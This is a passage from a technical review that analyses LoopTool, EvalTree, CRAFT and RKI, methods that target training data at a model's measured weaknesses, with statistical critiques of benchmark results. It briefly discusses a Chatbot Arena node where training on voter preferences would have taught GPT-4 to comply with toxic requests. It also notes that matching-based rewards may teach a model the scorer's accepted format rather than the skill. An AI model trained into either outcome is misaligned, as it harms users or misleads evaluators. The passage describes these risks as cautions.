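| Randomly generated examples added | 72.04 | 72.80 | 72.95 | 1.98 |
| Seed examples, ordered from easy to hard | 72.40 | 72.55 | 72.68 | 2.25 |

Training on the seed examples alone raised the score by 8.07 points, or 83% of LoopTool's total gain. The run with randomly chosen seeds is the most informative about probing because it used the same generator to write new examples but did not start from verified failures. It scored 1.48 points less than LoopTool. The run with randomly generated additions ended slightly below the run with no additions, so more synthetic data was not enough by itself.

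Qwen3-32B judged 12.3% of the round-one references wrong, and LoopTool corrected or discarded them. Zhang and colleagues did not run a control that trained a model on the seed examples with the same corrections but without a focus on failures. Some of LoopTool's lead over the seed-only run may therefore come from cleaner references, which a developer could also get by checking the data once. The paper does not say whether the run with random seeds used corrected references, so cleaner references could also explain some of the 1.48-point difference.

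### How certain is a difference of 1.5 points?

Zhang and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars. The rough calculation below uses the published scores and item counts and does not come from their paper.

The LoopTool paper describes BFCL-v3 as having 1,000 multi-turn items. The *bfcl v3* documentation page for EvalScope, a program that runs benchmarks, lists four multi-turn sets of 200 items each, or 800 in total. The reported score of 50.88% fits 800 items better, because it matches 407 correct answers out of 800 but no whole number out of 1,000.

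For a model that gets about half of the category's 800 items right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 800), or 1.8 percentage points. The category makes up about a third of the overall score, so it contributes 0.6 points of error. Adding the two single-turn categories, which have more than 1,000 items each, brings the standard error of the overall score to about 0.7 points.

The standard error of the difference between two models' scores depends on how often they fail the same items. If their results were independent, it would be about 1.0 point, and the 95% interval around LoopTool's 1.67-point lead over seed-only training would run from −0.4 to 3.7. But both models began as Qwen3-8B and answered the same questions, so their results are probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval would be 0.2 to 3.1. Calculating the actual interval would require the item-by-item results.

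Even the wider interval may be too narrow. The multi-turn sets seem to be variations on the same tasks, since the prompts in two of them have identical shortest and longest lengths and almost identical averages. If so, the 800 items carry less information than 800 unrelated ones would. The calculation also leaves out variation between training runs. Reinforcement learning depends on random sampling, so a second run of LoopTool could score higher or lower. The two runs that trained on seed examples in round one scored a reassuringly close 71.20% and 71.16%, but one pair of runs is limited evidence.

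Other evidence suggests that directing the data by failures helps. LoopTool led all four comparison models in rounds two, three and four, and every lead grew from one round to the next. These twelve comparisons aren't independent, because they all involve the same LoopTool run, but we would expect the leads to grow steadily if better data had a cumulative effect. On balance, the method probably does help. The size of the benefit is much less certain, and three or four repeated runs of LoopTool and the random-seed control would be more useful than another benchmark.

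### Which parts of the loop matter

Zhang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the training set in rounds two and three.

| Training set | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete LoopTool set | 73.00 | 74.34 |
| High-perplexity examples replaced by random correct ones | 72.31 | 73.50 |
| Generated examples replaced by more high-perplexity ones | 72.50 | 73.28 |
| Generated examples replaced by repeated error seeds | 72.38 | 73.43 |
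| Generated examples removed | 71.50 | 73.12 |
| No label verification | 71.30 | 72.61 |

Leaving out label verification lowered the score the most, by 1.7 points in both rounds. In this version, every mismatch counted as a model error, the original references stayed in place, and the generator wrote new examples from them. It scored 0.8 to 0.9 points below the model trained only on seed examples, so probing for failures without checking the references appears to have been worse than not probing. Each of these gaps is small enough to be chance, but a loss is plausible because about two thirds of the round-one cases with at least one wrong call had a wrong reference.

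The generated examples seem less important. Removing them lowered the score by 1.5 points in round two, but it also made the training set 36% smaller. When Zhang and colleagues made up the shortfall with repeated error seeds or high-perplexity examples, the drop was only 0.5 to 0.6 points in round two and 0.9 to 1.1 in round three. These are the fairer comparisons, and by the estimate above, none of the differences is clearly larger than sampling error.

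The generated examples had a larger effect on the failures themselves. Zhang and colleagues tested each version on examples the model had previously failed. Their bar chart appears to show the following accuracies:

| Training set | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete LoopTool set | 41% | 56% |
| Generated examples replaced by repeated error seeds | 36% | 50% |
| Generated examples replaced by high-perplexity ones | 34% | 44% |
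| Generated examples removed | 21% | 38% |

Training on four variations of an error seed thus improved the model's performance on that seed more than extra training on the seed itself did. Each round had well over a thousand error seeds, so differences of five or six points are unlikely to be due to sampling error alone.

Because the complete training set includes the error seeds, these percentages show whether the model learned examples it had practised, not how it handles new ones. In round two it still failed more than half of the practised examples. The starting accuracy is also unclear. If the test contains only genuine model errors, the starting accuracy was zero. If it contains all the error seeds, the starting accuracy in round two was 40%, because LoopTool had replaced the reference with the model's own answer for 40% of the seeds. In that case, the complete set produced almost no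 net improvement in round two, and the other versions made the model worse. Zhang and colleagues call the test cases "historically misclassified", which suggests the first reading but doesn't rule out the second.

### Later rounds and the cost of the loop

Zhang and colleagues ran two more rounds, and the score fell from 74.93% to 74.62% and then 74.24%. They suggest that the later training sets concentrate too heavily on difficult leftover cases. That may be right, but the total fall of 0.7 points is about the size of the standard error, so it is safer to say that the model stopped improving. They attribute the seed-only model's fall after round three to overfitting, but that fall, from 73.45% to 73.26%, is even smaller. They also used BFCL-v3 itself to choose four rounds, and picking the highest of several noisy scores makes the final result look slightly better than it is.

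The loop uses little compute compared with the training. In round one, the probe, judge and generator together took 10.4 GPU-hours, 6.5 of them for the generator. That was 6% of the 172 GPU-hours that GRPO took, and the share was 6.7% in each of the next two rounds. These figures exclude making the seed set, which seed-only training also needs. For a developer who already plans several rounds of reinforcement learning, even one extra point would justify the added computing time, especially since the seed-only model had stopped improving by round four. It might not justify the labour of building and checking the pipeline.

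### What the overall score hides

In LoopTool's results, relevance fell from 77.78% to 61.11% while irrelevance improved. This looks worrying because we would expect the same pattern from a model that had become reluctant to call tools.

But the relevance test is tiny. Every relevance score in the leaderboard table is a multiple of one eighteenth, so the test almost certainly has 18 items, and the model went from 14 correct to 11. A drop of three items is too small to show that the model now calls tools too rarely. The other categories contain far more items that require a call, and accuracy on those rose. A developer who plans to deploy the model should still test it on a few hundred new relevance items, because users would be annoyed if it failed to call a tool when it should.

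Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on six benchmarks outside tool calling. They report that it matched or surpassed the original on all six, but its score on MMLU-redux, a test of general knowledge, fell very slightly, from 87.72% to 87.37%. Scores rose by 1.4 points on IFEval, which tests instruction following, by 3.8 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench and by 1.2 on the mathematics benchmark Math-500.

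The most impressive gains are ten points on each of the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each edition has 30 questions, so the model solved 21 instead of 18 on one and 20 instead of 17 on the other. Six more correct answers out of 60 could easily be luck. The results give no sign that training on tool calls badly damaged other abilities, but they are weak evidence that it improved mathematical reasoning. They also don't include the seed-only model, so probing may not have caused any improvement there is.

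Another table in the paper sorts the model's remaining failures by type:

| Share of failures (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax and format | 9.2 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Parameters | 62.1 | 54.3 | 48.7 | 42.4 |
| Reasoning and context | 38.7 | 41.2 | 49.5 | 57.1 |
| Total | 110.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The first column adds up to 110%. A misprint of 38.7 for 28.7 would explain it, but the same incorrect column appears twice in the paper.

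Zhang and colleagues take the table as evidence of an automatic curriculum, in which the model first stops making formatting mistakes and then works on harder problems. But the training examples also changed. The share of multi-turn conversations rose from 50% in round one to 71% in round four, and the average conversation grew from 2.1 turns to 5.2. Longer conversations give the model more chances to lose track of context, so the share of such errors could rise even if its abilities stayed the same. Showing how the model changed would require testing every checkpoint on the same examples.

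### Why a probing method needs a static benchmark

The probe's failure counts cannot measure progress because the training sets kept getting harder. Qwen3-32B, the judge, counted 1,152 model errors after round one, 2,257 after round two and 2,734 after round three, out of 18,304 examples each time. The failure rate more than doubled, from 6.3% to 14.9%, while the score on BFCL-v3 rose from 71.20% to 74.34%. The evidence of improvement and the comparisons with the four control models therefore both rely on BFCL-v3, which stayed fixed.

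This makes the quality of the benchmark important. LoopTool's reward uses the same kind of strict matching as the official BFCL scoring, so GRPO trains the model to satisfy that rule. Part of the eight-point gain from reinforcement learning may come from the model learning which forms of a correct call the scoring software accepts. This objection applies less to the 1.5 to 2 points credited to using the model's failures, because the control models trained with the same reward.

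Errors in the benchmark are a further concern. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 results from four tool-calling benchmarks, including BFCL's fourth version. The experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 cases, or 18.5%. Some evaluators rejected valid but unexpected solutions, and others relied on wrong reference answers. The 18.5% is an average over four quite different benchmarks, so BFCL's own error rate may differ. Still, label errors affect both the training data and the final test, and LoopTool's judge corrects only the training data.

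### Three related systems

*ToolACE-R* also tests the model on its training examples, but measures difficulty over eight sampled answers per example, with partial credit for calls with some correct arguments. Zeng, Liu and colleagues discarded examples the model always answered perfectly and those on which it averaged 10% or less, then used supervised fine-tuning on the rest and repeated the process. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 76.83% to 86.33% on BFCL's single-turn calls. Without the selection it reached 85.04%, so choosing examples by difficulty added 1.3 points, similar to the benefit of directing data by failures in LoopTool.

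Two ToolACE-R experiments are relevant to LoopTool's design. Measuring difficulty with one sampled answer instead of eight lowered the score by only 0.4 points, so LoopTool may lose little by relying on a single answer. Keeping the hardest examples while dropping more of the easy ones lowered the score by 1.0 point. LoopTool keeps hard examples if its judge confirms the reference answer. ToolACE-R has no judge, so discarding its hardest examples may have been a crude way to remove examples with wrong reference answers.

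InfTool, described in *Close the Loop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses a loop closer to LoopTool's. It tests the model after each round, separates easy examples from hard ones, and has other language models write new examples aimed at the hard ones. The paper reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 19.8% to 70.9% on BFCL-v3. But the 19.8% is the base model's score, from before it had learned to follow instructions. Qwen's own instruction-trained version scored 62.2%, which is a more useful comparison for anyone choosing a model.

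Supervised fine-tuning took InfTool's model to 65.3%, and the rounds of reinforcement learning with new data added the last 5.6 points. InfTool had no control that used the same reinforcement learning on untargeted data, so this gain combines the effects of reinforcement learning and targeted data, which LoopTool's controls separate. Supervised fine-tuning alone gave comparable performance with 50,000 examples, about twice as much data. The loop may therefore have reduced the amount of data needed rather than raised the level of ability the model reached.

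Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind ToolACE-R, used a loop in *ToolLoop* to repair training examples while generating them, not to find failures in the model being trained. When a check found a fault in a request or a call, the generator received a description of the fault and tried again, up to three times. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the resulting 11,000 examples rose from 82.14% to 86.40% on BFCL's single-turn calls. Some of the functions in the training data came from BFCL, so the team also trained a version of the model without the functions that overlapped with the test, and it scored 86.07%.

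When LoopTool discarded faulty examples instead of repairing them, the model scored 82.56%, 3.8 points below the full system. This comparison isn't quite fair, because discarding also left fewer examples, perhaps a quarter fewer judging by how often each stage needed a retry. With no checking, the score fell to 79.97%, which is worse than before training. In both ToolLoop and LoopTool, synthetic data without adequate checks harmed the model.

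| System | What guides the next data | BFCL score before and after | Lead over the closest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoopTool | Verified greedy failures | 65.19 → 74.93 (all of v3) | 1.5 (random seeds) |
| ToolACE-R | Average accuracy over eight attempts | 76.83 → 86.33 (single-turn) | 1.3 (no selection) |
| InfTool | Examples the model answers inconsistently | 19.8 → 70.9 (all of v3) | No such control |
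| ToolLoop | Faults in the generated examples | 82.14 → 86.40 (single-turn) | 3.8 (faulty examples discarded) |

In the last column, the benefit of a particular choice of data is usually much smaller than the total gain a paper reports. The column can't be used to rank the four methods, because the models, training methods and parts of the benchmark differ.

### Where BFCL stands now

LoopTool's third place on the BFCL-v3 leaderboard dates from June 2025. Li, Zhang and colleagues' later table for the same version lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 78.9% and Gemini 3 Pro at 76.8%, and those models are now about a year old. The single-turn part no longer separates strong models sensibly. In the ToolLoop results, the original 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 82.14% on that part, compared with 84.19% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 76.12% for GPT-5.2.

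GPT-5.2 probably scored below a model that runs on a laptop because its output didn't match the format the benchmark expects, not because it was worse at calling tools. The InfTool table has an even clearer case, in which OpenAI's o3 scores zero in all four categories that require several calls at once. Comparisons between models from different developers are therefore much less trustworthy on BFCL than comparisons between versions of one model, like those in LoopTool's controls.

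The fourth version of the benchmark adds tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format changes, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*. These are closer to the weaknesses that Patil and colleagues found in 2025, when the best models did well on single calls but still had trouble with memory and long tasks. Li, Zhang and colleagues went back to version 3 because every item added in version 4 gave a score of zero in their set-up. Zhang and colleagues tested LoopTool only on version 3, where its largest gains were in multi-turn conversations.

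## EvalTree: from benchmark results to a list of weaknesses

LoopTool looks for failures in its own training examples and uses a static benchmark only to measure progress. A benchmark can also direct training if the developer keeps the result for every item. EvalTree groups a benchmark's items by the skill they need and calculates a model's accuracy on each group. It then lists the low-accuracy skills in plain language, which is called a weakness profile. Zeng and colleagues had a language model write training examples for the weaknesses on such a list. Training on 128 of these examples raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MATH from 48.7% to 52.4%.

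### Building the capability tree

EvalTree builds its groups in four stages, using only the questions and their reference solutions. First, GPT-4o mini reads each question with its solution and writes a short phrase describing the skill required. The phrase must leave out the question's details so that questions with different content can receive similar phrases.

Second, an embedding model converts each phrase into a vector, a long list of numbers. Phrases with similar meanings get similar vectors.

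Third, a standard algorithm called K-means divides the vectors into clusters. EvalTree tries every number of clusters from 2 to 10 and keeps the division with the highest silhouette score, which measures how much closer each vector is to its own cluster than to the nearest other one. It then divides each cluster the same way, and stops when no division has a positive score. The result is a tree whose root contains the whole benchmark. Each branch contains a narrower group of questions, and each leaf is a single question.

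Fourth, GPT-4o mini names the groups from the bottom up. It reads the descriptions of a node's children and writes one phrase that covers them all, such as "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles".

The developer can now calculate a model's accuracy at every node. The tree doesn't depend on the model's answers, so the same tree works for any number of models. Building it takes one call to GPT-4o mini for each question and one for each group. Two older methods cost about 8 and 20 times as much as EvalTree to produce a list of 20 weaknesses on MATH.

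The tree groups questions by how GPT-4o mini describes them, not by whether models tend to fail them together. A weakness that affects many topics, such as arithmetic errors in long calculations, would be spread over many branches and might not make any one of them look weak. A low score at a node can also mean that its questions are hard for every model. EvalTree can't find a weakness that the benchmark doesn't test, which is why systems such as ProbeLLM search beyond benchmarks.

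### Testing whether a node is weak

The developer chooses an accuracy threshold, τ, below which a capability counts as weak. A low score on a few questions could be bad luck, so EvalTree applies a binomial test at each node. The test gives the probability that a model with a true accuracy of τ would score as low as observed or lower. If that probability is below 5%, the node passes the test for weakness.

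GPT-4o mini solved 49.1% of the questions at the trigonometry node on MATH. Suppose, for illustration, that the node has 118 questions and the model solved 58 of them, which is very close to that share. With a threshold of 60%, the expected number of correct answers is 118 × 0.6 = 70.8, and the standard deviation is √(118 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 5.3. A score of 58 is therefore about 2.4 standard deviations too low. The exact calculation adds up the probabilities of every score from 0 to 58:

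p = Σ C(118, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁸⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 58

This comes to about 1.1%, so the node passes. It would also pass at any threshold above roughly 57%. It would fail at 55%, even though the observed accuracy is six points lower, because a model with a true accuracy of 55% would answer 58 or fewer questions correctly about 12% of the time.

Smaller nodes pass the test only at much lower scores. The table shows the highest passing score for three node sizes at a 60% threshold, and how often the test would detect a model whose true accuracy is 45%.

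| Questions in the node | Highest passing score | Chance of detecting a true accuracy of 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 (0%) | 5% |
| 20 | 7 (35%) | 25% |
| 118 | 61 (52%) | 94% |

EvalTree will therefore miss most narrow weaknesses unless they are extreme or the benchmark has many questions about them.

EvalTree works down from the root and adds a node to the profile only if the node has at least 5 questions, passes the test, and has no direct child with 20 or more questions that fails the test. Otherwise it moves on to the node's children. Zeng and colleagues added the condition on children to avoid labels that are too broad. If a model is weak at algebra overall but good at basic operations, "algebra" is a misleading label. After adding a node, EvalTree ignores everything below it, so no question belongs to two weaknesses.

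A drawback of this condition is that a child can fail the test because it has too few questions. Suppose the trigonometry node had a child with 20 questions, of which the model solved 8. At 40%, the model does worse on the child than on the node as a whole, but the probability of such a score is 5.7%, just over the limit, so the child fails the test. EvalTree would then reject the trigonometry node, just as it would if the model were good at part of it.

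### Many tests on one tree

A tree built from thousands of questions has many nodes, and the test at each one can raise a false alarm. Suppose 200 nodes are large enough to test and the model's true accuracy is exactly 60% on all of them. Up to 5% of the tests, or about ten, would still find a weakness. Zeng and colleagues do not correct for this, but they suggest allowing for it when choosing τ. A lower τ does make false alarms rarer, but the developer still wouldn't know how many remain.

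The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, would be much stricter. The trigonometry node in the example, with a probability of 1.1%, would pass if the correction were for four tests but not for five. The correction is probably too strict for a tree, because a node shares its questions with its parent and children, so their tests are far from independent.

False alarms matter less here than in a medical trial because most of them occur at nodes where the true accuracy is close to the threshold. A node with 20 or 118 questions and a true accuracy of 65% would cause a false alarm less than 1% of the time. A developer who writes a few training examples for a capability with a true accuracy of 61% instead of 59% loses little.

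The better safeguard is to check the weak nodes on new questions. Zeng and colleagues built the tree for MATH from 4,000 questions and held back 1,000 others, then placed each of these on the tree by comparing its vector with the cluster centres. Accuracy on the new questions under weak nodes was generally below τ, and it dropped as they lowered τ. It also dropped with τ on CollegeMath, a separate benchmark. This shows that the profile as a whole identifies real weaknesses, though individual entries could still be false alarms.

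An apparent weakness is sometimes a fault in the benchmark. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to vote for the better of two answers. When Zeng and colleagues ranked 64 models at each node of its tree, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models, including Alpaca 13B, at a node about ethical and sensitive communication. An automatic filter flagged 19.5% of the requests at that node as toxic, compared with 4.7% overall. When only one of the two answers was toxic, voters at this node preferred the toxic one 87% of the time. Training GPT-4 to remove this "weakness" would have taught it to comply with toxic requests. EvalTree has no equivalent of LoopTool's judge, which catches wrong references one at a time, so someone should read the questions in a weak node before generating training data from it.

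### Comparing weakness profiles

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two earlier methods. In TextDiff, GPT-4o sees 50 questions that the evaluated model failed and 50 that it solved, then lists 20 possible weaknesses. QualEval has GPT-4o mini write a flat list of 20 capabilities for the benchmark and assigns each question to two of them. Both methods then report the capabilities with the lowest accuracy.

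One comparison measured how poorly the model did on held-out questions for each reported weakness. The model had the lowest accuracy on MATH, and the lowest win rate on WildChat10K, a set of real user requests, on the weaknesses that EvalTree reported. TextDiff reported ten weaknesses for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, including matrices and determinants, where the model scored 60%, above its overall 48.7%.

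Low accuracy on the reported weaknesses doesn't show that a method found all of them, and nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues therefore invented a model. They wrote down ten weaknesses for MATH, such as solving polynomial equations with Vieta's formulas, and had GPT-4o mini decide which questions tested each one. They then drew a right or wrong result for every question, with

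P(correct) = 0.7 × dᵐ

where m is the number of weaknesses the question tests. At d = 0.2, the imaginary model solves 70% of questions that test no weakness, 14% of those that test one and 2.8% of those that test two. These are the results for that setting, with ten weaknesses reported by each method:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
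| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Precision is the average share of a reported weakness's questions that test a true weakness, recall is the average share of a true weakness's questions that the profile covers, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. QualEval had almost perfect recall because its categories are broad. It reported a weakness in "linear, polynomial, and quadratic equations", whereas EvalTree named Vieta's formulas. For generating training data, EvalTree's higher precision probably matters more than its lower recall, since examples aimed at a broad category would mostly cover things the model can already do. But EvalTree missed an average of about a fifth of each true weakness's questions, which matters to a developer who wants a complete list.

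A drop from 70% to 14% is also much easier to detect than most real weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with d = 0.4 and 0.5, where accuracy falls to 28% and 35%, and EvalTree still had the best F1 scores. But a short phrase can describe every weakness the invented model has. Real models may also fail in ways that don't correspond to any named skill, and the test doesn't measure how EvalTree would handle those failures.

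### Training on the weaknesses

For the training experiment on MATH, Zeng and colleagues set τ to 40%, which gave nine weaknesses for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. To make each training example, they picked one weakness at random and gave GPT-4o mini the weakness's description and five questions from its node. GPT-4o mini wrote a new question, with instructions not to copy or paraphrase the five, and then solved it in a separate step. They fine-tuned Llama on 128 of these examples, about 14 for each weakness, and tested it on the 1,000 held-back questions.

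With EvalTree, accuracy rose from 48.70% to 52.42%, a gain of 3.72 points. The comparison model trained on 128 examples that GPT-4o mini wrote from a general description of the mathematics in the benchmark. The paper reports that EvalTree's gain was 2.5 times the comparison model's, so the general examples must have added about 1.5 points. The two gains differ by only about 2.2 points, or 22 of the 1,000 test questions.

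EvalTree's examples also worked better than those generated from the TextDiff and QualEval profiles, and slightly better than 128 questions taken directly from the profiling set. The last result is surprising because the profiling questions come from the same source as the test.

The 52.42% has a standard error of 0.28 points across five training runs. This error reflects variation between runs but not the choice of test questions, and a different sample of 1,000 questions could noticeably change the 2.2-point difference.

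On DS-1000, a benchmark of Python problems in data science, DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B improved from 29.20% to 36.90% after training on examples for five weaknesses. When Zeng and colleagues built the tree with a different clustering algorithm, the score was 3.5 points lower on DS-1000, at 33.36%, and slightly higher on MATH, at 52.88%. The training result thus depends quite a lot on how the tree divides the questions, and the MATH result did not show which algorithm would do better on DS-1000.

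The profiling and test sets shared no questions, but both came from one benchmark, and the generator was given five profiling questions for every example it wrote. Part of the gain may therefore come from familiarity with the benchmark's style, as in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment on MuSR, although the model trained on general examples should have had some of the same benefit. Zeng and colleagues used CollegeMath to check the weak nodes but did not report the trained model's score on it.

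The method also needs a benchmark on which the model gets many questions wrong. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in January on Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for 500 of the MATH questions, with 96.4%. That leaves 18 wrong answers, which are too few to separate many weaknesses. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark.

### CRAFT: from questions to grading criteria

A long answer can be good in some respects and bad in others. A financial analysis, for example, might use the right formula but take a figure from the wrong line of the accounts. EvalTree gives each question one skill description and one position in the tree, so it can identify the kinds of question a model is weak on, but not which part of an answer went wrong.

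*CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds the tree from grading rubrics instead. A rubric lists the requirements that an answer must meet, such as citing the controlling statute, and a grader marks each one separately. CRAFT uses the rubrics from PRBench, which has 629 finance prompts with 10,806 criteria and 532 legal prompts with 9,637, or about 17 to 18 criteria per prompt. A language model describes the capability behind each criterion, and CRAFT groups these descriptions into a tree with six levels. The top two levels follow PRBench's own categories. For the other four, CRAFT forms the smallest groups with K-means, and language models then write broader categories and assign the groups to them.

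The model being diagnosed answers every prompt, and a language-model judge marks each criterion as passed or failed. A node's score is the share of its criteria that the model passed. CRAFT selects weak nodes without a statistical test. It considers only nodes with more than 30 criteria, starts with a low maximum score, and raises it until it has enough nodes. For a node with 30 criteria and a score of 40%, the standard error is about 9 points if the results are independent. It is probably larger, because results for criteria that apply to the same answer are probably related, so some nodes will be selected partly by chance.

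For each weak node, a generator writes 40 prompts, and a stronger model answers them. Gupta and colleagues compared CRAFT with EvalTree and with untargeted examples written from randomly chosen prompts, using about 1,000 training examples from each method. They fine-tuned four models on each set and tested them on seven legal and six finance benchmarks, none of which was used in the diagnosis. The scores below are averages over the benchmarks in each domain.

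| Model and domain | Random | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, legal | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, legal | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B, legal | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, finance | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, finance | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, finance | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, finance | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |

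CRAFT had the highest average in seven of the eight cases. Its mean lead was 3.1 points over random examples and 2.4 over EvalTree, but three large differences, all for Qwen3-4B and Llama, account for most of this lead. EvalTree beat random examples in only five of the eight cases, by an average of 0.7 points, a much weaker result than it had on MATH. One likely reason is that it had only about 600 prompts per domain to build a tree from, compared with 4,000 questions on MATH. Methods also often do less well when other researchers run them as baselines.

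The final test is better designed than EvalTree's. Its benchmarks come from other sources and mostly use multiple choice, classification and short numerical answers, whereas the rubrics grade long answers, so a model can't do well on these benchmarks just by imitating the style of PRBench.

Because the formats differ, some of the differences between methods may also reflect how well the model still followed instructions after training on long answers, rather than how much law or finance it knew. After training on EvalTree's examples, Gemma-3-4B scored 15.8% on a set of four-option bar-exam questions, where guessing would give about 25%. It was probably failing to give its answer in the expected form. Qwen3-4B's score on another multiple-choice legal test had a standard deviation of 16 points across repeated runs of the same trained model, which also suggests trouble with the format.

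Gupta and colleagues report no scores for the models before training, so the table shows which training set was best but not whether any of them helped. Their standard deviations cover repeated answers from one trained model, not repeated training. Their other experiment, which compares CRAFT's way of selecting nodes with selection from a single level of the tree, gives a rough idea of the remaining noise. In that experiment, the full method scores 50.4 for Qwen3-4B on the legal benchmarks, compared with 53.0 in the main results. This 2.6-point difference is larger than CRAFT's lead over EvalTree in five of the eight cases.

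In that experiment, choosing weak nodes from any level beat the better of the two single-level versions by 0.2 to 6.7 points across all four comparisons. For Llama on the legal benchmarks, the single-level versions scored 43.6 and 40.1, below the 46.9 for random examples in the main results. If the two sets of scores are roughly comparable, targeting the wrong nodes was worse than using random examples.

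The averages also obscure losses on some tests. Qwen3-8B scored 1.6 points higher overall with CRAFT than with EvalTree. It scored 12.7 points higher on a test of financial sentiment, but 10 points lower on TAT-QA, which requires calculations from tables and text, and 8.3 points lower on FinanceBench, which consists of questions about company filings. A developer who wanted a model to analyse accounts would have done better with EvalTree's training set, or with the random one, which led to even higher scores on TAT-QA and FinanceBench.

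### One weakness, several possible causes

EvalTree and CRAFT assume that once a developer knows where a model is weak, more examples of that kind will help. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough*, object that the same failure can have different causes. If a model answers a question about a company's safety rules incorrectly, it may never have learned the rule, may have learned it but be unable to recall it reliably, or may recall it but fail to apply it. The first problem calls for training on the documents, the second for practice at recall, and the third for worked cases.

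They call this knowledge-state aliasing and formalize it. Let w be an observed weakness, z and z′ two states of the model that could both produce it, and A*(z) the set of repairs that work best in state z. If A*(z) and A*(z′) have no repair in common, a rule that depends only on w can't be optimal in both states, because it gives the same repair in both.

Suppose that reading the documents would add 10 points if the model doesn't know the rule, but only 1 if it knows the rule and can't apply it, while worked cases would add 2 and 8. A developer who can't tell which problem the model has, and who picks one kind of training, could miss out on 7 points by choosing the documents or 8 by choosing worked cases. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how often such cases arise or how large the losses are. A mixture of both kinds of training might add 8 points if the model doesn't know the rule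 and 7 if it can't apply it, and then not knowing which problem it has would matter very little.

Jiang and colleagues provide evidence that the states differ. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct could not recall a fact unaided, it still picked the right answer from a list 37.8% of the time. Among items where it failed to apply knowledge, it could neither recognise nor recall the related facts in 29.1% and could recall all of them in 13.3%, with the rest in between.

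The states also change during training. Among items that still failed the application test after the first round, 57.1% showed a different pattern of recognition and recall. The share with complete recall rose from 12.2% to 40.9%. A developer who looked only at the application test would have seen no change in these items, even though for many of them the model had learned the facts and now needed practice in using them.

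### Choosing a repair from the model's state

Their alternative, Recursive Knowledge Improvement (RKI), first turns a collection of documents into a graph of entities and relations. It divides the graph into small units, such as a single fact or a chain of connected facts, and generates both test questions and training data from them. After each round of training, RKI tests the model again, lists the weak units and updates six scores for acquisition, recognition, recall, understanding, reasoning and application. The weak units determine what the next round covers, and the scores guide the choice between more exposure to the text, recall practice and examples of using the knowledge.

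The main test has 600 questions, in Chinese, about a company's internal safety and compliance documents, which the model must answer without seeing the documents. The score rose from 17.41 before training to 31.50, 51.03 and then 58.92 over three rounds. Jiang and colleagues compared this with several other ways of choosing the training:

| How the developer chooses the training | Score |
|---|---|
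| Exposure and recall only | 23.17 |
| At random | 29.33 |
| State estimated once and never updated | 39.00 |
| Examples of using the knowledge only | 48.00 |
| All the data at once | 50.50 |
| Weak units only, ignoring the state | 53.75 |
| Weak units and current state (RKI) | 58.92 |

Using the state along with weak units scored 5.17 points higher than using weak units alone, a difference of about 31 questions. The 95% interval is about 1 to 9 points, calculated by the same rough method as for LoopTool, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results. The interval doesn't cover differences between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

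The version that never updated its estimate scored 14.75 points lower than the one that ignored the state, so an outdated diagnosis was much worse than none. This suggests that using one EvalTree profile for several rounds of training is risky. LoopTool avoids the problem by testing the model again after every round, though it always applies the same kind of repair.

It is less clear that the 5.17 points come from resolving the ambiguity in the formal argument. That argument concerns individual weaknesses, where the model may need facts to correct one failure and practice to correct another. RKI's six scores, however, describe the whole model and don't track each weak unit separately. They can show that the model has read most of the material and should move on to applying it, but not that it still lacks a particular rule. The experiment therefore supports choosing the right kind of training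 for each stage more directly than it supports diagnosing each weakness.

RKI's average lead of 18.41 points over the best earlier method also needs some care, because it averages two very different results. RKI led by 5.90 points on HotpotEval, a public set of questions that combine several facts, and by 30.92 on the company documents. Jiang and colleagues ran the comparisons in the table only on the company test, and outsiders can't repeat them because the documents are confidential. The language model that grades the answers seems reliable, since it agreed with human graders on 96 of 100 answers from the company test.

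### How far EvalTree's results answer the objection

Jiang and colleagues did not run EvalTree or CRAFT, so their experiment isn't a direct comparison. Their results suggest that the objection is correct but that its practical effect may be moderate. RKI gained 41.5 points over the untrained model. Choosing the training from weak units alone gained 36.3 points, or 88% of that. Even training only on examples of using the knowledge gained 30.6 points.

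EvalTree's experiment on MATH shows that a standard repair, worked solutions targeted at the model's weaknesses, can do better than untargeted examples even when the causes of those weaknesses are unknown. But 128 examples can hardly teach a model much new mathematics, so they probably helped Llama 3.1 8B apply more reliably the methods it already knew. Not knowing the cause is likely to matter more when the model lacks the necessary facts, such as the contents of confidential company documents, because practice at reasoning won't supply them.

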